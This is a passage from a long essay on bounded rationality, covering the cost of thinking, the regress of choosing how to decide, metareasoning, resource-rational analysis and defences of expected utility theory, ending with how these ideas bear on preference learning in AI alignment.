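| Weighted adding | 1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68 | 1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68 |
| Equal weights | 0.89 − 0.17 = 0.72 | 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50 |
| Lexicographic choice | 0.69 − 0.12 = 0.57 | 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 |

A person with this fixed aversion to effort would use equal weights for one kind of problem and lexicographic choice for the other. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2022) supports the economist's view. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues looked for the strategies that make the best use of limited computation, and rediscovered both take-the-best and weighted adding. They also tested more than 2,300 people in a Mouselab task.

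The reply can't be tested if the economist can pick a new cost of effort to fit each result. To test it, researchers could measure the cost in one task and use it to predict when the same person will change methods in another. They could also vary people's past experience while keeping the present problem the same. Strategy selection learning predicts that someone who has earned money with take-the-best 200 times will be slower to give it up than someone who has done so 20 times, even if both know it no longer works. If they weigh effort against accuracy, both should change as soon as they know. Rieskamp reports that participants in a study by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer adapted only slowly to a new environment, but the participants may have needed time to notice the change.

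Two results are harder for the economist to explain. Newell's participants knew the price of the clues from the start, yet many began with a rule that was too expensive. In the *When time is money* experiments, taking longer to decide reduced participants' winnings. They generally adapted well, but those told to aim for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort. People therefore respond to costs and benefits but do not reliably choose the method with the highest payoff.

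Even if the economist is right, the fixed rule ranks methods of deciding rather than gambles. A student might choose A from the first table when she has a minute to think but C when she has only 15 seconds. If she strictly prefers each gamble when she chooses it, no single utility function for the payoffs fits both choices.

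## Whether choosing how to decide can itself be optimal

If people choose between methods of deciding, expected utility theory may apply to that choice too. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1952 that following the theory takes time and effort. He later used "type II rationality" to mean maximizing expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of thinking. Type I rationality is ordinary maximization, without that allowance.

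Suppose option A is worth 10 to an agent, and option B is equally likely to be worth 12 or 4. Without further thought she should take A, because B is worth only 8 on average. If she works out B's value first, she will take B when it is worth 12 and A when it is not, for an average of

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11

Thinking therefore gains her 1 on average, so she should do it only if it costs less than 1. If it costs 0.4, she ends up with 10.6 on average. If it costs 1.5, she ends up with 9.5 on average, which is worse than taking A at once.

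Calculating resembles opening one of Weitzman's boxes, except that a box contains a fact about the world that the agent doesn't know, while a calculation only reveals what follows from things she already knows. Expected utility theory assumes that she has drawn all those conclusions. Savage gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would entail paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

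### The regress

The agent needed a calculation to find out that thinking would gain her 1. Suppose thinking reduces her payoff by 0.9, and working out whether to think reduces it by another 0.2. She will correctly conclude that thinking is worthwhile, but she will end up with 11 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 9.9, so she should have taken A straight away. To know this in advance, she would have needed another calculation, which would also have reduced her payoff.

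The general argument has four premises:

- Finding the best option takes effort, so an agent must use some method of deciding, and methods differ in what they cost and how well they choose.
- Choosing a method is itself a decision.
- An agent decides rationally only if she uses the best method, after allowing for its cost.
- Finding the best method also takes effort, and no calculation takes its own cost into account.

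Someone who tries to choose the optimal way to decide needs a second method to choose the first, a third to choose the second, and so on forever. The economist Sidney Winter raised this problem in 1975. *Deciding How to Decide* (Smith 1991) examines whether there really is a regress, and *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk 1996) includes the problem in a survey of bounded rationality.

An infinite regress can be harmless. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives the example of common knowledge in game theory. Each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end, yet game theorists use the idea without difficulty. Mongin counts a regress of decisions as harmless if every level from some point onwards yields the same recommendation. To test whether optimization meets this condition, he adapts a model that he and Bernard Walliser published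 in 1988.

Suppose a firm's best output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. The firm pays programmers to work out its output, and a rule with more possible outputs costs more to program. If the firm ignores that cost, its best rule is "100 if wages are low, 60 if they are high". If it counts the cost, "always produce 100" is better when wages are low, because it leads to the same output for less money, and "always produce 60" is better when wages are high for the same reason. But choosing between these two rules according to the wage is again a rule with two possible results, so a cheaper rule replaces it at the next level. Mongin proves that with costs of this kind, these replacements never end unless the firm's best output is the same at every wage.

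The example is less damaging than it looks. If all rules with a single output cost the same, the firm produces 100 units at low wages on every level, and only its method changes from level to level. Also, a firm that can pick "always produce 100" because wages are low has already solved the problem it was paying the programmers to solve. Mongin acknowledges that the regress would be quite different if the wage did not affect costs at every level, and he calls the case against optimization an argument rather than an impossibility theorem.

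Mongin also answers two common replies. Some economists say that people never reason beyond the first few levels, so the higher ones don't matter. But someone who optimizes on three levels and then stops is fully optimizing only if it was best to stop there, and an economist can't show that it was without knowing the costs on the higher levels. Others say that every decision rule leads to a regress. This is true, but some of these regresses are harmless. A firm could optimize on the first two levels and keep its existing rule on every higher level. The policy might be inefficient, but no higher-level decision would overturn it.

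### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tries to show that the regress ends. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She can see the number, so in one sense she knows what the gamble pays, but she hasn't worked out whether the number is prime. Lipman treats her uncertainty like any other uncertainty about the state of the world, except that some of the states are logically impossible. If the number is prime, she may still consider a state in which it isn't. Thinking consists of ruling out such states.

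If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the number is prime, the gamble is worth $80 to her on average, so without thinking she should take the $100. Knowing the answer would raise her average to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = $140. An economist who wants to predict what she will do therefore has to include more options than these two. Lipman builds the full set in steps:

- Start with the agent's actions and her uncertainty about them.
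- Add every procedure she could use to reduce that uncertainty, such as testing the number on a calculator before she chooses.
- Add her uncertainty about those procedures, such as how long the test would take.
- Add every procedure for reducing the new uncertainty, such as reading a book about algorithms first, and continue in the same way.

The regress ends if this construction reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way the agent could reduce her uncertainty about any option in the set. Going through levels one, two, three and so on is not generally enough. For example, a procedure that begins with a calculation about the first level, continues with one about the second, and never stops moving up doesn't belong to any numbered level, because each is too low to contain all of it. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the numbered levels, using transfinite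 numbers, which extend counting past infinity, and proves that a long enough series always reaches a fixed point.

The proof needs few assumptions. Adding options must not change how the agent sees the ones she already had. There must also be a limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels of uncertainty a single calculation can draw on. If she could carry out every conceivable calculation, there would always be more calculations than the model's states could describe, and no fixed point would exist.

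Lipman assumes that, at the fixed point, the agent chooses whichever option seems best to her. This assumption allows for the limits on her reasoning, because they already affect how she sees her options. She may be badly wrong about the chance that the number is prime or about how long the test will take, but it would be strange for her to see one option as best and choose another.

This ends the regress for an economist who wants a consistent model, but it doesn't help the agent with the 500-digit number. The result doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and it assumes her perceptions rather than deriving them from the problem she faces. It also implies that she can never resolve all her uncertainty, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects that problems with so many levels have little to do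 with the ones people face. Lipman can reply that only the modeller has to go through the levels. But then calling her choice "optimal" rules out very little, since almost anything she does could be the best option as she sees it. As Lipman says, the model needs further assumptions about her perceptions before it yields results.

### Judging each level separately

The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that an agent should stop the regress by satisficing. At some level of the regress, she decides she has deliberated enough and acts. Thorstad replies that satisficing requires an aspiration level, an order of search and a way of adjusting the aspiration level, and that she could deliberate about each of these too.

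Thorstad's own solution is to reject the third premise. Whether an act is rational depends on how it compares with other acts, and whether a method is rational depends on how it compares with other methods. Suppose someone needs a hotel room for a conference and decides to book the first one she finds for less than $150 within five miles. She turns down an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one for $149. Her method may have been the best available, given how long a full comparison would have taken. The booking was still a mistake, because the room she turned down had a higher expected utility. On this view, a rational method can lead to an irrational act, and an act can be rational even if nobody chose the method behind it.

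Each level is then an ordinary decision problem, and the agent doesn't have to solve them all together. People probably face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate at the higher ones. Even someone who could deliberate at the twelfth level would probably do best not to.

This is a good answer for anyone who uses expected utility theory to judge choices. It is less useful as guidance, because the hotel guest still has to pick a method and the theory gives her no easy way to find the best one.

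### Looking one step ahead

Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to think, or by which method, before acting. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a practical way to do it. They define the value of a computation as

expected utility of the option that will look best afterwards − expected utility of the option that looks best now − cost of the computation

In the example of A and B, the value of the computation is 11 − 10, minus the utility lost by thinking. The agent estimates the value of each computation she could do next, does the most valuable one, and estimates again. When no computation has a positive value, she acts. An exact estimate would have to allow for all the computations she might do later, so she pretends she will act immediately after the next one.

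This shortcut can make her stop too early. Suppose she wins 100 if she picks the right one of two equally likely answers. She can check as often as she likes. Each check costs 2 and has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, whatever the other checks show. The first check raises her chance of winning from 50% to 70%, so it is worth 20 − 2 = 18. A second check appears worthless. If it agrees with the first, she keeps her answer. If it disagrees, she is back to 50% and has no reason to change her answer. She therefore stops after one check.

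But there is a 42% chance that the second check would disagree with the first, in which case a third check would gain her another 20. Planning for both would raise her average winnings by 0.42 × 20 = 8.4, at an average cost of 2 + 0.42 × 2 = 2.84. She would discover this by looking two steps ahead, but that takes more effort, and how far ahead to look is another decision about method. The shortcut stops the regress at a convenient point without showing that it is the best point.

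### Leaving the choice to a designer

In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian instead called a program bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would have higher expected utility in the environments the machine will face. The machine doesn't have to choose its program, so the regress doesn't arise.

Suppose thinking raises a machine's gross payoff from 10 to 11 in 80% of its decisions, and from 10 to 20 in the other 20%. Thinking subtracts 2 from that payoff, and a quick test that distinguishes the two kinds of decision subtracts 0.1.

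| Program | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| Never think | 10 |
| Always think | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 10.8 |
| Run the test, and think only if the gain is large | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (20 − 2) − 0.1 = 11.5 |

Running the test is the best of these programs. A designer would have to work this out, which also takes effort, so in one sense the regress has only moved to the designer. But the designer does this work once, while the machine benefits every time it decides. If finding the third program takes 70 more units of effort than settling for "always think", the gain of 0.7 units per decision makes up the difference after 100 decisions.

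Evolution could also supply the program, without calculating anything. However, natural selection can only favour programs that have arisen, and it favours those that worked in past environments. Neither a designer nor evolution has prepared a person specifically for her one decision about whether to have a child.

### Algorithms as options

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, make the choice of an algorithm part of the decision problem. The agent's options are algorithms instead of acts, and the expected utility of algorithm M is

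Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M)

Here s is the state, t is the input the agent receives, and the sum covers every combination of the two. Complexity can stand for running time, memory or even how hard the algorithm is to find. The agent may be unsure how long an algorithm will run or whether its answer will be right, so both output and complexity can vary with the state. As in Lipman's model, some states may be logically impossible.

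In one example, a person without a computer wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass unless the answer is obvious. Passing makes sense for someone who hates losing money, but a person who maximizes expected dollars should guess if she is more than 50.05% sure of her answer. If a wrong answer cost $100,000, she would need to be about 99% sure.

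The approach also explains why people pay for information that has no value under the standard theory. Suppose a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and its combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't make any secret number more or less likely, so under the standard theory those digits are worthless. But they reduce the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, which could make opening the safe feasible.

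Some apparent biases also look reasonable once we account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Harvard professors who already had a health plan switched to new options much less often than new faculty chose them. A professor who is fairly happy with her plan may rationally decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the effort. Similarly, someone who has read several pieces of evidence may be so confident in her conclusion that the next piece isn't worth reading, so early evidence influences her more than late evidence.

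The agent in this framework is still assumed to pick the best algorithm without spending any effort on the comparison. Complexity can include the difficulty of finding an algorithm, which shortens the regress but doesn't end it, because the final maximization still takes no effort.

### A price on information

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, replace expected utility with a quantity called free energy, a term from physics. Let Q(x) be the probability that an agent would choose option x before deliberating, and P(x) the probability that she chooses it afterwards. She should pick the probabilities P that maximize

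Σ P(x)·U(x) − (1/α) · Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is her expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved her from where she started, and is zero if P and Q are the same. A higher α reduces the penalty for deliberation, so she comes closer to maximizing expected utility. The best P(x) is proportional to Q(x)·e^(α·U(x)).

Suppose the conservationist is choosing between the status quo, worth 20, and the chemical treatment, worth 30. She initially leans towards neither, and α is 0.1.

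| Probability of choosing the chemical | Expected utility | Information cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no deliberation) | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 0.73 | 27.3 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 6.9 | 23.1 |

Her optimal probability of choosing the better option is 0.73. She therefore picks the worse one about 27% of the time, because making sure she never did would leave her worse off overall.

She doesn't need to evaluate the formula to behave this way. She can draw an option at random from Q and accept it with probability e^(α·(U − 30)), where 30 serves as an aspiration level. She always accepts the chemical when she draws it, but accepts the status quo only 37% of the time and otherwise draws again. She ends up with the chemical 73% of the time without ever comparing the two. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar procedure with a million options. Its performance depended on the mix of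 good and bad options, but not on how many there were.

The procedure requires no further decisions about how to decide, which is an advantage over a method that has to find the maximum first. But something must still set α and the aspiration level. Using this measure of information also means assuming that a person's mental effort is proportional to how far her choice probabilities move, which may not be true.

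### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use the idea of optimal thinking to explain how people reason. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version resource-rational analysis. A researcher describes a problem that people face, specifies which mental operations they could use and how much time and effort each takes, and works out the best way to use them. The researcher then compares this with what people do, and revises the assumptions about operations, time and effort if the two don't match.

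In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues used the method to study planning. Participants had to find a good route through a branching map with a hidden gain or loss at each location. Before moving, they could pay to reveal the gain or loss at a location by clicking on it, so their clicks showed which possible outcomes they had considered.

The best way to plan depends on the map. Suppose every route has two stops, with a gain or loss of 1 at the first and 20 at the second. It makes sense to start with the second stops, because no gain or loss at the first could outweigh one at the second. If the large amounts are at the first stops instead, it makes sense to start there.

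Callaway and colleagues worked out optimal planning strategies and compared them with simpler ones, such as best-first search, which always explores the route that looks most promising so far. Best-first search was nearly optimal in some conditions but not in others, and people adapted accordingly. Their planning was broadly consistent with the optimal model but not with any single simple strategy. It also departed systematically from the optimal model, perhaps because the model left out some mental limits.

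Like the economist's account of rule switching, this explanation can't be tested if the researcher adds a new limit or cost whenever people depart from the model. Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximizes.

However, people's choices can contradict the assumption that costs stay fixed. Suppose someone declines to do a calculation that would gain her 1, so its cost to her must be at least 1. If she then does an equally difficult calculation for a gain of 0.5, no single cost fits both choices. The planning experiment is more informative than most because the researchers set the fee for each click, although they could not observe what it cost participants to think about the numbers their clicks revealed.

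### A harder problem than the original

Finding the best way to use limited resources on a problem can be harder than solving the problem itself. Suppose an agent has only two options, but there are ten yes-or-no facts she could work out before choosing. Each fact can be unknown, true or false, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states of knowledge. A complete plan for thinking has to specify, for each state, whether she should stop and, if not, which fact she should work out next. With 20 facts, there are about 3.5 billion states. Working out all 20 facts would be far easier than finding the best plan for working out some of them.

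Psychologists can reply that they do this calculation themselves, and that people may have reached a similar strategy through evolution or practice. That is reasonable for tasks people repeat often, because they can spread the effort of finding a strategy over many decisions. Russell and Subramanian instead relax the standard, counting a program as good enough if it would match the best one when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor.

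Neither reply helps a person who faces an unfamiliar problem only once, because she can only guess how much thought it deserves. The guess may do little harm, since Thorstad argues that the effort of moving up a level rises quickly while the benefit soon diminishes. But her method is then optimal only by luck, or in Lipman's sense that it seemed best to her.

### Deciding how much effort to make

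If people chose their methods optimally, they should be able to judge early how hard a problem is and plan their effort to match. Bossaerts found that they don't seem to do this, and brain signals recorded early in a task do not correlate with measures of the problem's difficulty. Yet the effort people end up making matches the difficulty.

People may therefore decide whether to continue as they go along, instead of choosing a plan at the start. This counts against theories on which people select a strategy by predicting its benefits and the time and effort it will take. It counts less against Russell and Wefald's approach, in which the agent reconsiders after every step and needs no overall budget. It doesn't affect type II rationality as a standard.

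But reconsidering after every step works only if the agent can estimate what the next step will gain her. In the knapsack experiments, many participants who had found the best set didn't realize it. Someone who can't tell whether her choice can be improved has no good way to estimate what another minute of thought would gain her.

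## General defences of expected utility theory

Many defenders of expected utility theory start from the point that someone can make the wrong choice even if she can't tell whether it could be improved. They hold that the theory defines the best choice, and that finding it is a separate problem.

### A standard, not a procedure

An agent's utilities and probabilities determine which of her options has the highest expected utility, much as the rules of chess determine which moves in a position are winning. A winning move is still winning even if no grandmaster can find it. Likewise, limits on time, memory and computing power explain why people miss the best option, but they don't change which option is best. In the knapsack example, the greedy method gave the conservationist projects worth 322 when she could have had 375, so she fell short of the best option even if the method was a sensible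 use of her time.

The expected utility standard can still rank the choices people make when nobody can compute the best option, even though it would be unfair to blame anyone for missing that option. The conservationist can see that projects worth 367 are better than projects worth 322 without knowing that 375 is possible. Camara's greedy method is proven to achieve at least half of the best value, and people can rely on that guarantee without knowing what the best value is. The standard is much less useful when even comparing two options is intractable, as in Liu's model of the moth trial, because the conservationist then has to settle for approximate comparisons that may be wrong.

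Missing inputs are a more serious problem. The chess analogy assumes there is a fact for the player to miss. If the graduate has a gap in her preferences between architecture and teaching, there is no such fact, and any single utility function we give her will misdescribe her. One response is to weaken the standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms. The graduate could do so in favour of either job, so this standard does not determine which she should choose.

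Missing options are an intermediate case. An adviser who knows about the chemical treatment can truthfully tell the conservationist that she overlooked a good option, even if she chose rationally from the options she had listed.

### Acting as if

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage offered a different defence in 1948, using the example of an expert billiard player. He shoots as if he knew the mathematical formulas for the paths of the balls, and we can predict his shots on that assumption even though he has never seen them. In a 1953 essay, Friedman argued more generally that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. On this view, it doesn't matter whether people have a list of options or a set of utilities in mind.

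The defence is most plausible for people who, like the billiard player, have had a lot of practice and feedback. It also means the theory can be tested by its predictions. In the comparison by Peterson and colleagues, expected utility theory predicted about 81% of majority choices between gambles, which is respectable. But in Las Vegas, a utility function fitted to the players' choices would have predicted the wrong order of prices for most players who chose the likely bet.

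An economist can avoid such failures by describing the outcomes in more detail, but this makes the theory trivial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may value an apple more than an orange, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits her behaviour just as well. By the same method, an agent that does nothing maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to doing nothing.

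Several restrictions give the theory empirical content again:

- Fix the outcomes in advance. If only the type of fruit counts, and not when she gets it, someone who keeps paying to swap an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple has no utility function.
- Keep the same utility function across decisions. An economist can then estimate it from some choices and test it on others. The function that assigns 1 to a single shopping trip is useless for predicting the next one.
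- Fix the probabilities independently, for example by stating them in an experiment. Otherwise the economist can attribute any surprising choice to a strange belief.
- Limit the form of the utility function, for example by assuming that more money is always better.

Each restriction adds an assumption that may be false. For instance, many AI researchers assume that the utility of a sequence of events is the sum of separate rewards, one for each moment. This assumption rules out much behaviour, but makes it hard to represent someone who wants to keep a promise, because the value of her act depends on what she said earlier. To represent her, the researcher would have to include the promise in the description of the present moment.

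Even a successful prediction doesn't establish what is good for a person. Someone who perfectly maximizes a utility function behaves the same as someone who perfectly minimizes its negative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out such perverse interpretations.

### Using the axioms to form preferences

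Decision analysts help people and organizations make difficult decisions. They can accept that a client has no ranking of her options when she arrives, because they use the axioms to help her form one. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described methods for doing this in a 1976 textbook. Suppose an analyst wants to find out how much the conservationist values clearing different areas of cactus, from 0 to 100 hectares. A typical session might go as follows:

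1. The analyst sets the utility of clearing nothing at 0 and that of clearing 100 hectares at 100.
2. The analyst asks what area, cleared for certain, would be as good as an even chance of 0 or 100 hectares. To avoid anchoring her on one number, the analyst suggests areas that are alternately too large and too small, until she finds it hard to choose. She settles on 40 hectares, which therefore has a utility of 50.
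3. She considers an even chance of 40 or 100 hectares and says that it is as good as 65 for certain, so 65 has a utility of 75.
4. She considers an even chance of 0 or 40 hectares and says that it is as good as 16 for certain, so 16 has a utility of 25.
5. As a check, the analyst asks about an even chance of 16 or 65 hectares. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 75 = 50, so she should answer 40. She answers 38.
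6. The analyst points out the conflict, and she revises her answers until they agree.

The analyst can also reverse the question and ask her what chance of clearing all 100 hectares, rather than none, would be as good as clearing 40 for certain. To be consistent, she should say 50%. This is a useful check because answers in hectares and answers in probabilities are likely to have different biases.

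She can remove the conflict by changing 38 to 40, or by keeping 38 and changing 16 to 20 in step 4. If we join the points with straight lines, the second correction gives 16 hectares a utility of 20, and gives both 38 hectares and the even chance of 16 or 65 a utility of 47.5. Suppose she then has to choose between clearing 20 hectares for certain and a 27% chance of clearing all 100, with nothing otherwise. After the first correction, 20 hectares has a utility of about 29, so she should take the certain option. After the second, it has a utility of 25, so she should take the gamble.

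The axioms therefore show that her answers conflict, but she has to decide which one to change. The check is still useful, because she might not otherwise have noticed the conflict. The risk is that she invents an answer to satisfy the analyst when she has no preference. The analyst can let her give a range instead and see whether the recommendation changes within it. If it doesn't, she doesn't need to choose a single answer.

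### A constructive version of the theorem

The usual expected utility theorem assumes a complete preference ranking. In *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, Prasad (2023) proves a version for an agent who learns her preferences bit by bit, through observation, measurement or calculation.

In the original table, releasing the moth is worth 100 times its chance of success and the status quo is worth 20. Suppose the conservationist can run trials, but each shows only that the chance lies between two values. If a trial shows that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.4, she can assert that she prefers release. If it shows that the chance is between 0.1 and 0.3, she can't assert a preference for either option. She can't yet compare them, which is different from being indifferent. A better trial might narrow the range to between 0.25 and 0.3, and she would then prefer release. If the chance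 is exactly 0.2, she will never be able to compare the options, because every range around 0.2 includes values on both sides.

In Prasad's framework, an assertion is true only where some observation could confirm it. The proofs therefore do not use the law of the excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or has a true negation. The standard theorem relies on that principle. In classical logic, an agent who does not strictly prefer any lottery to any other is indifferent between all of them. In Prasad's framework, she might instead be unable to compare any of them. Prasad gives an example of preferences that satisfy suitable versions of the usual axioms but that no continuous expected utility function represents.

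To rule out such examples, Prasad adds a condition called minimal comparability. Around every possible value of the unknown quantity, there must be a range in which the agent can assert either a preference for some lottery over another or indifference between all lotteries. Each lottery then has an expected utility that varies continuously with the unknown quantity, and two lotteries are comparable exactly when their expected utilities are. A slightly stronger condition lets utility functions from overlapping ranges combine into one. Without it, the agent might be able to rank one pair of lotteries in one range and only a different pair in another, and the separate functions might not fit together.

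The theorem is a good answer to the objection that nobody starts with a complete ranking. But it assumes that more detailed information never overturns a preference the agent has already asserted, so it describes someone who gradually uncovers a ranking, not someone whose ranking depends on how the question is put. It doesn't fit the graduate either. If no further information would make her prefer one job to the other, she counts as indifferent on Prasad's definition, yet a small raise doesn't settle her choice.

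### Protection against loss

Money pumps seem to provide a practical reason to obey the axioms, since anyone who violates them risks a sure loss. The money pump for completeness depends on disputed premises, as Thornley's reply to Gustafsson shows. Continuity is also hard to defend this way. Someone who violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a bad outcome, and just as much to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be foolish, but she isn't certain to lose anything she values, because she gets a little more safety for her money.

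Even if every money pump worked, protecting against them might not be worth it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Adam Bales (2023), who argues for this point. Bales was responding to the prediction that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility because competent systems avoid exploitation, but much of his argument also applies to people.

Satisfying the axioms protects an agent from exploitation less than it seems to. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows her preferences, controls the goods she wants and is willing to exploit her. Company boards, for example, often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If three directors rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies still vote this way despite fierce competition. And an agent who satisfies every axiom can still lose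 money to fraud, threats or a trader who knows more than she does.

Conforming to expected utility theory also has disadvantages. An investor who spends a week making her preferences consistent can't spend it studying the market. For many utility functions, perfect consistency is computationally intractable. And an agent with cyclic preferences has to give one of them up. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and reverses the last preference. She will then be willing to pay to exchange C for A, which is worse by her original preferences.

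Suppose a person has cyclic preferences and would lose $5 each time someone traded her round the cycle. There is a 1% chance each year that somebody will discover the cycle, and she would notice and stop after 20 rounds. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 20 × 5 = $1 a year. If finding and removing the cycle took $100 worth of her time, she would need a century to recover that amount. A bank that quotes thousands of prices a day to rivals looking for mistakes has far more to lose.

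The risk of exploitation is therefore a good reason to be consistent where exploitation is likely and consistency takes little effort, but not a reason to satisfy every axiom in every possible choice. A defender of expected utility theory can accept this, since weighing losses by their probabilities is itself expected utility reasoning.

### Modelling people and AI systems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply these limits to AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses. Engineers use the comparisons to train a model that gives every response a score, called its reward, and then train the AI system to produce responses with high scores.

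To infer what people want, researchers often assume that a person picks an option with a probability proportional to

e^(β × expected utility)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. This allows for errors, but assumes that the best option is always the likeliest choice. A system that used this assumption to learn from the prices people set in Las Vegas would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone preferred the long shots, including the players who had chosen the likely bets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using resource-rational models of people instead, and representing incomplete preferences with several utility functions or a range of utilities.

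They also reject the view that advanced AI systems must be expected utility maximizers. One alternative is a system whose preferences are complete within each task but not across tasks. It would try to do the current task well but have no reason to steer its user towards an easier one. They admit that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale. They accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. For general-purpose assistants, they propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to the assistant's social role.

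The practice they criticize is widespread. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 87% used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. But they selected papers that cited four influential publications, all closely associated with learning from human feedback or preferences, so these figures probably overstate how common the approach is in the field.

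Grace (2021) defends part of this approach in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She disputes the AI researcher Rohin Shah's earlier argument that money pumps and similar arguments give no reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals consistently. Some pressure toward consistency is compatible with Bales's argument, since it may be too weak to outweigh the disadvantages of full consistency.

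*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) defends learning from human comparisons on political grounds. Engineers can collect judgements that one response is better than another, correct the worst harms and keep revising, without first describing a perfectly just system. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that the lack of fixed principles, which critics consider a defect, is a strength when people's values differ. This is a plausible defence of using comparisons, but it doesn't justify turning them into a single scale. A reward model scores every response, so it ranks even pairs between which people have no preference.
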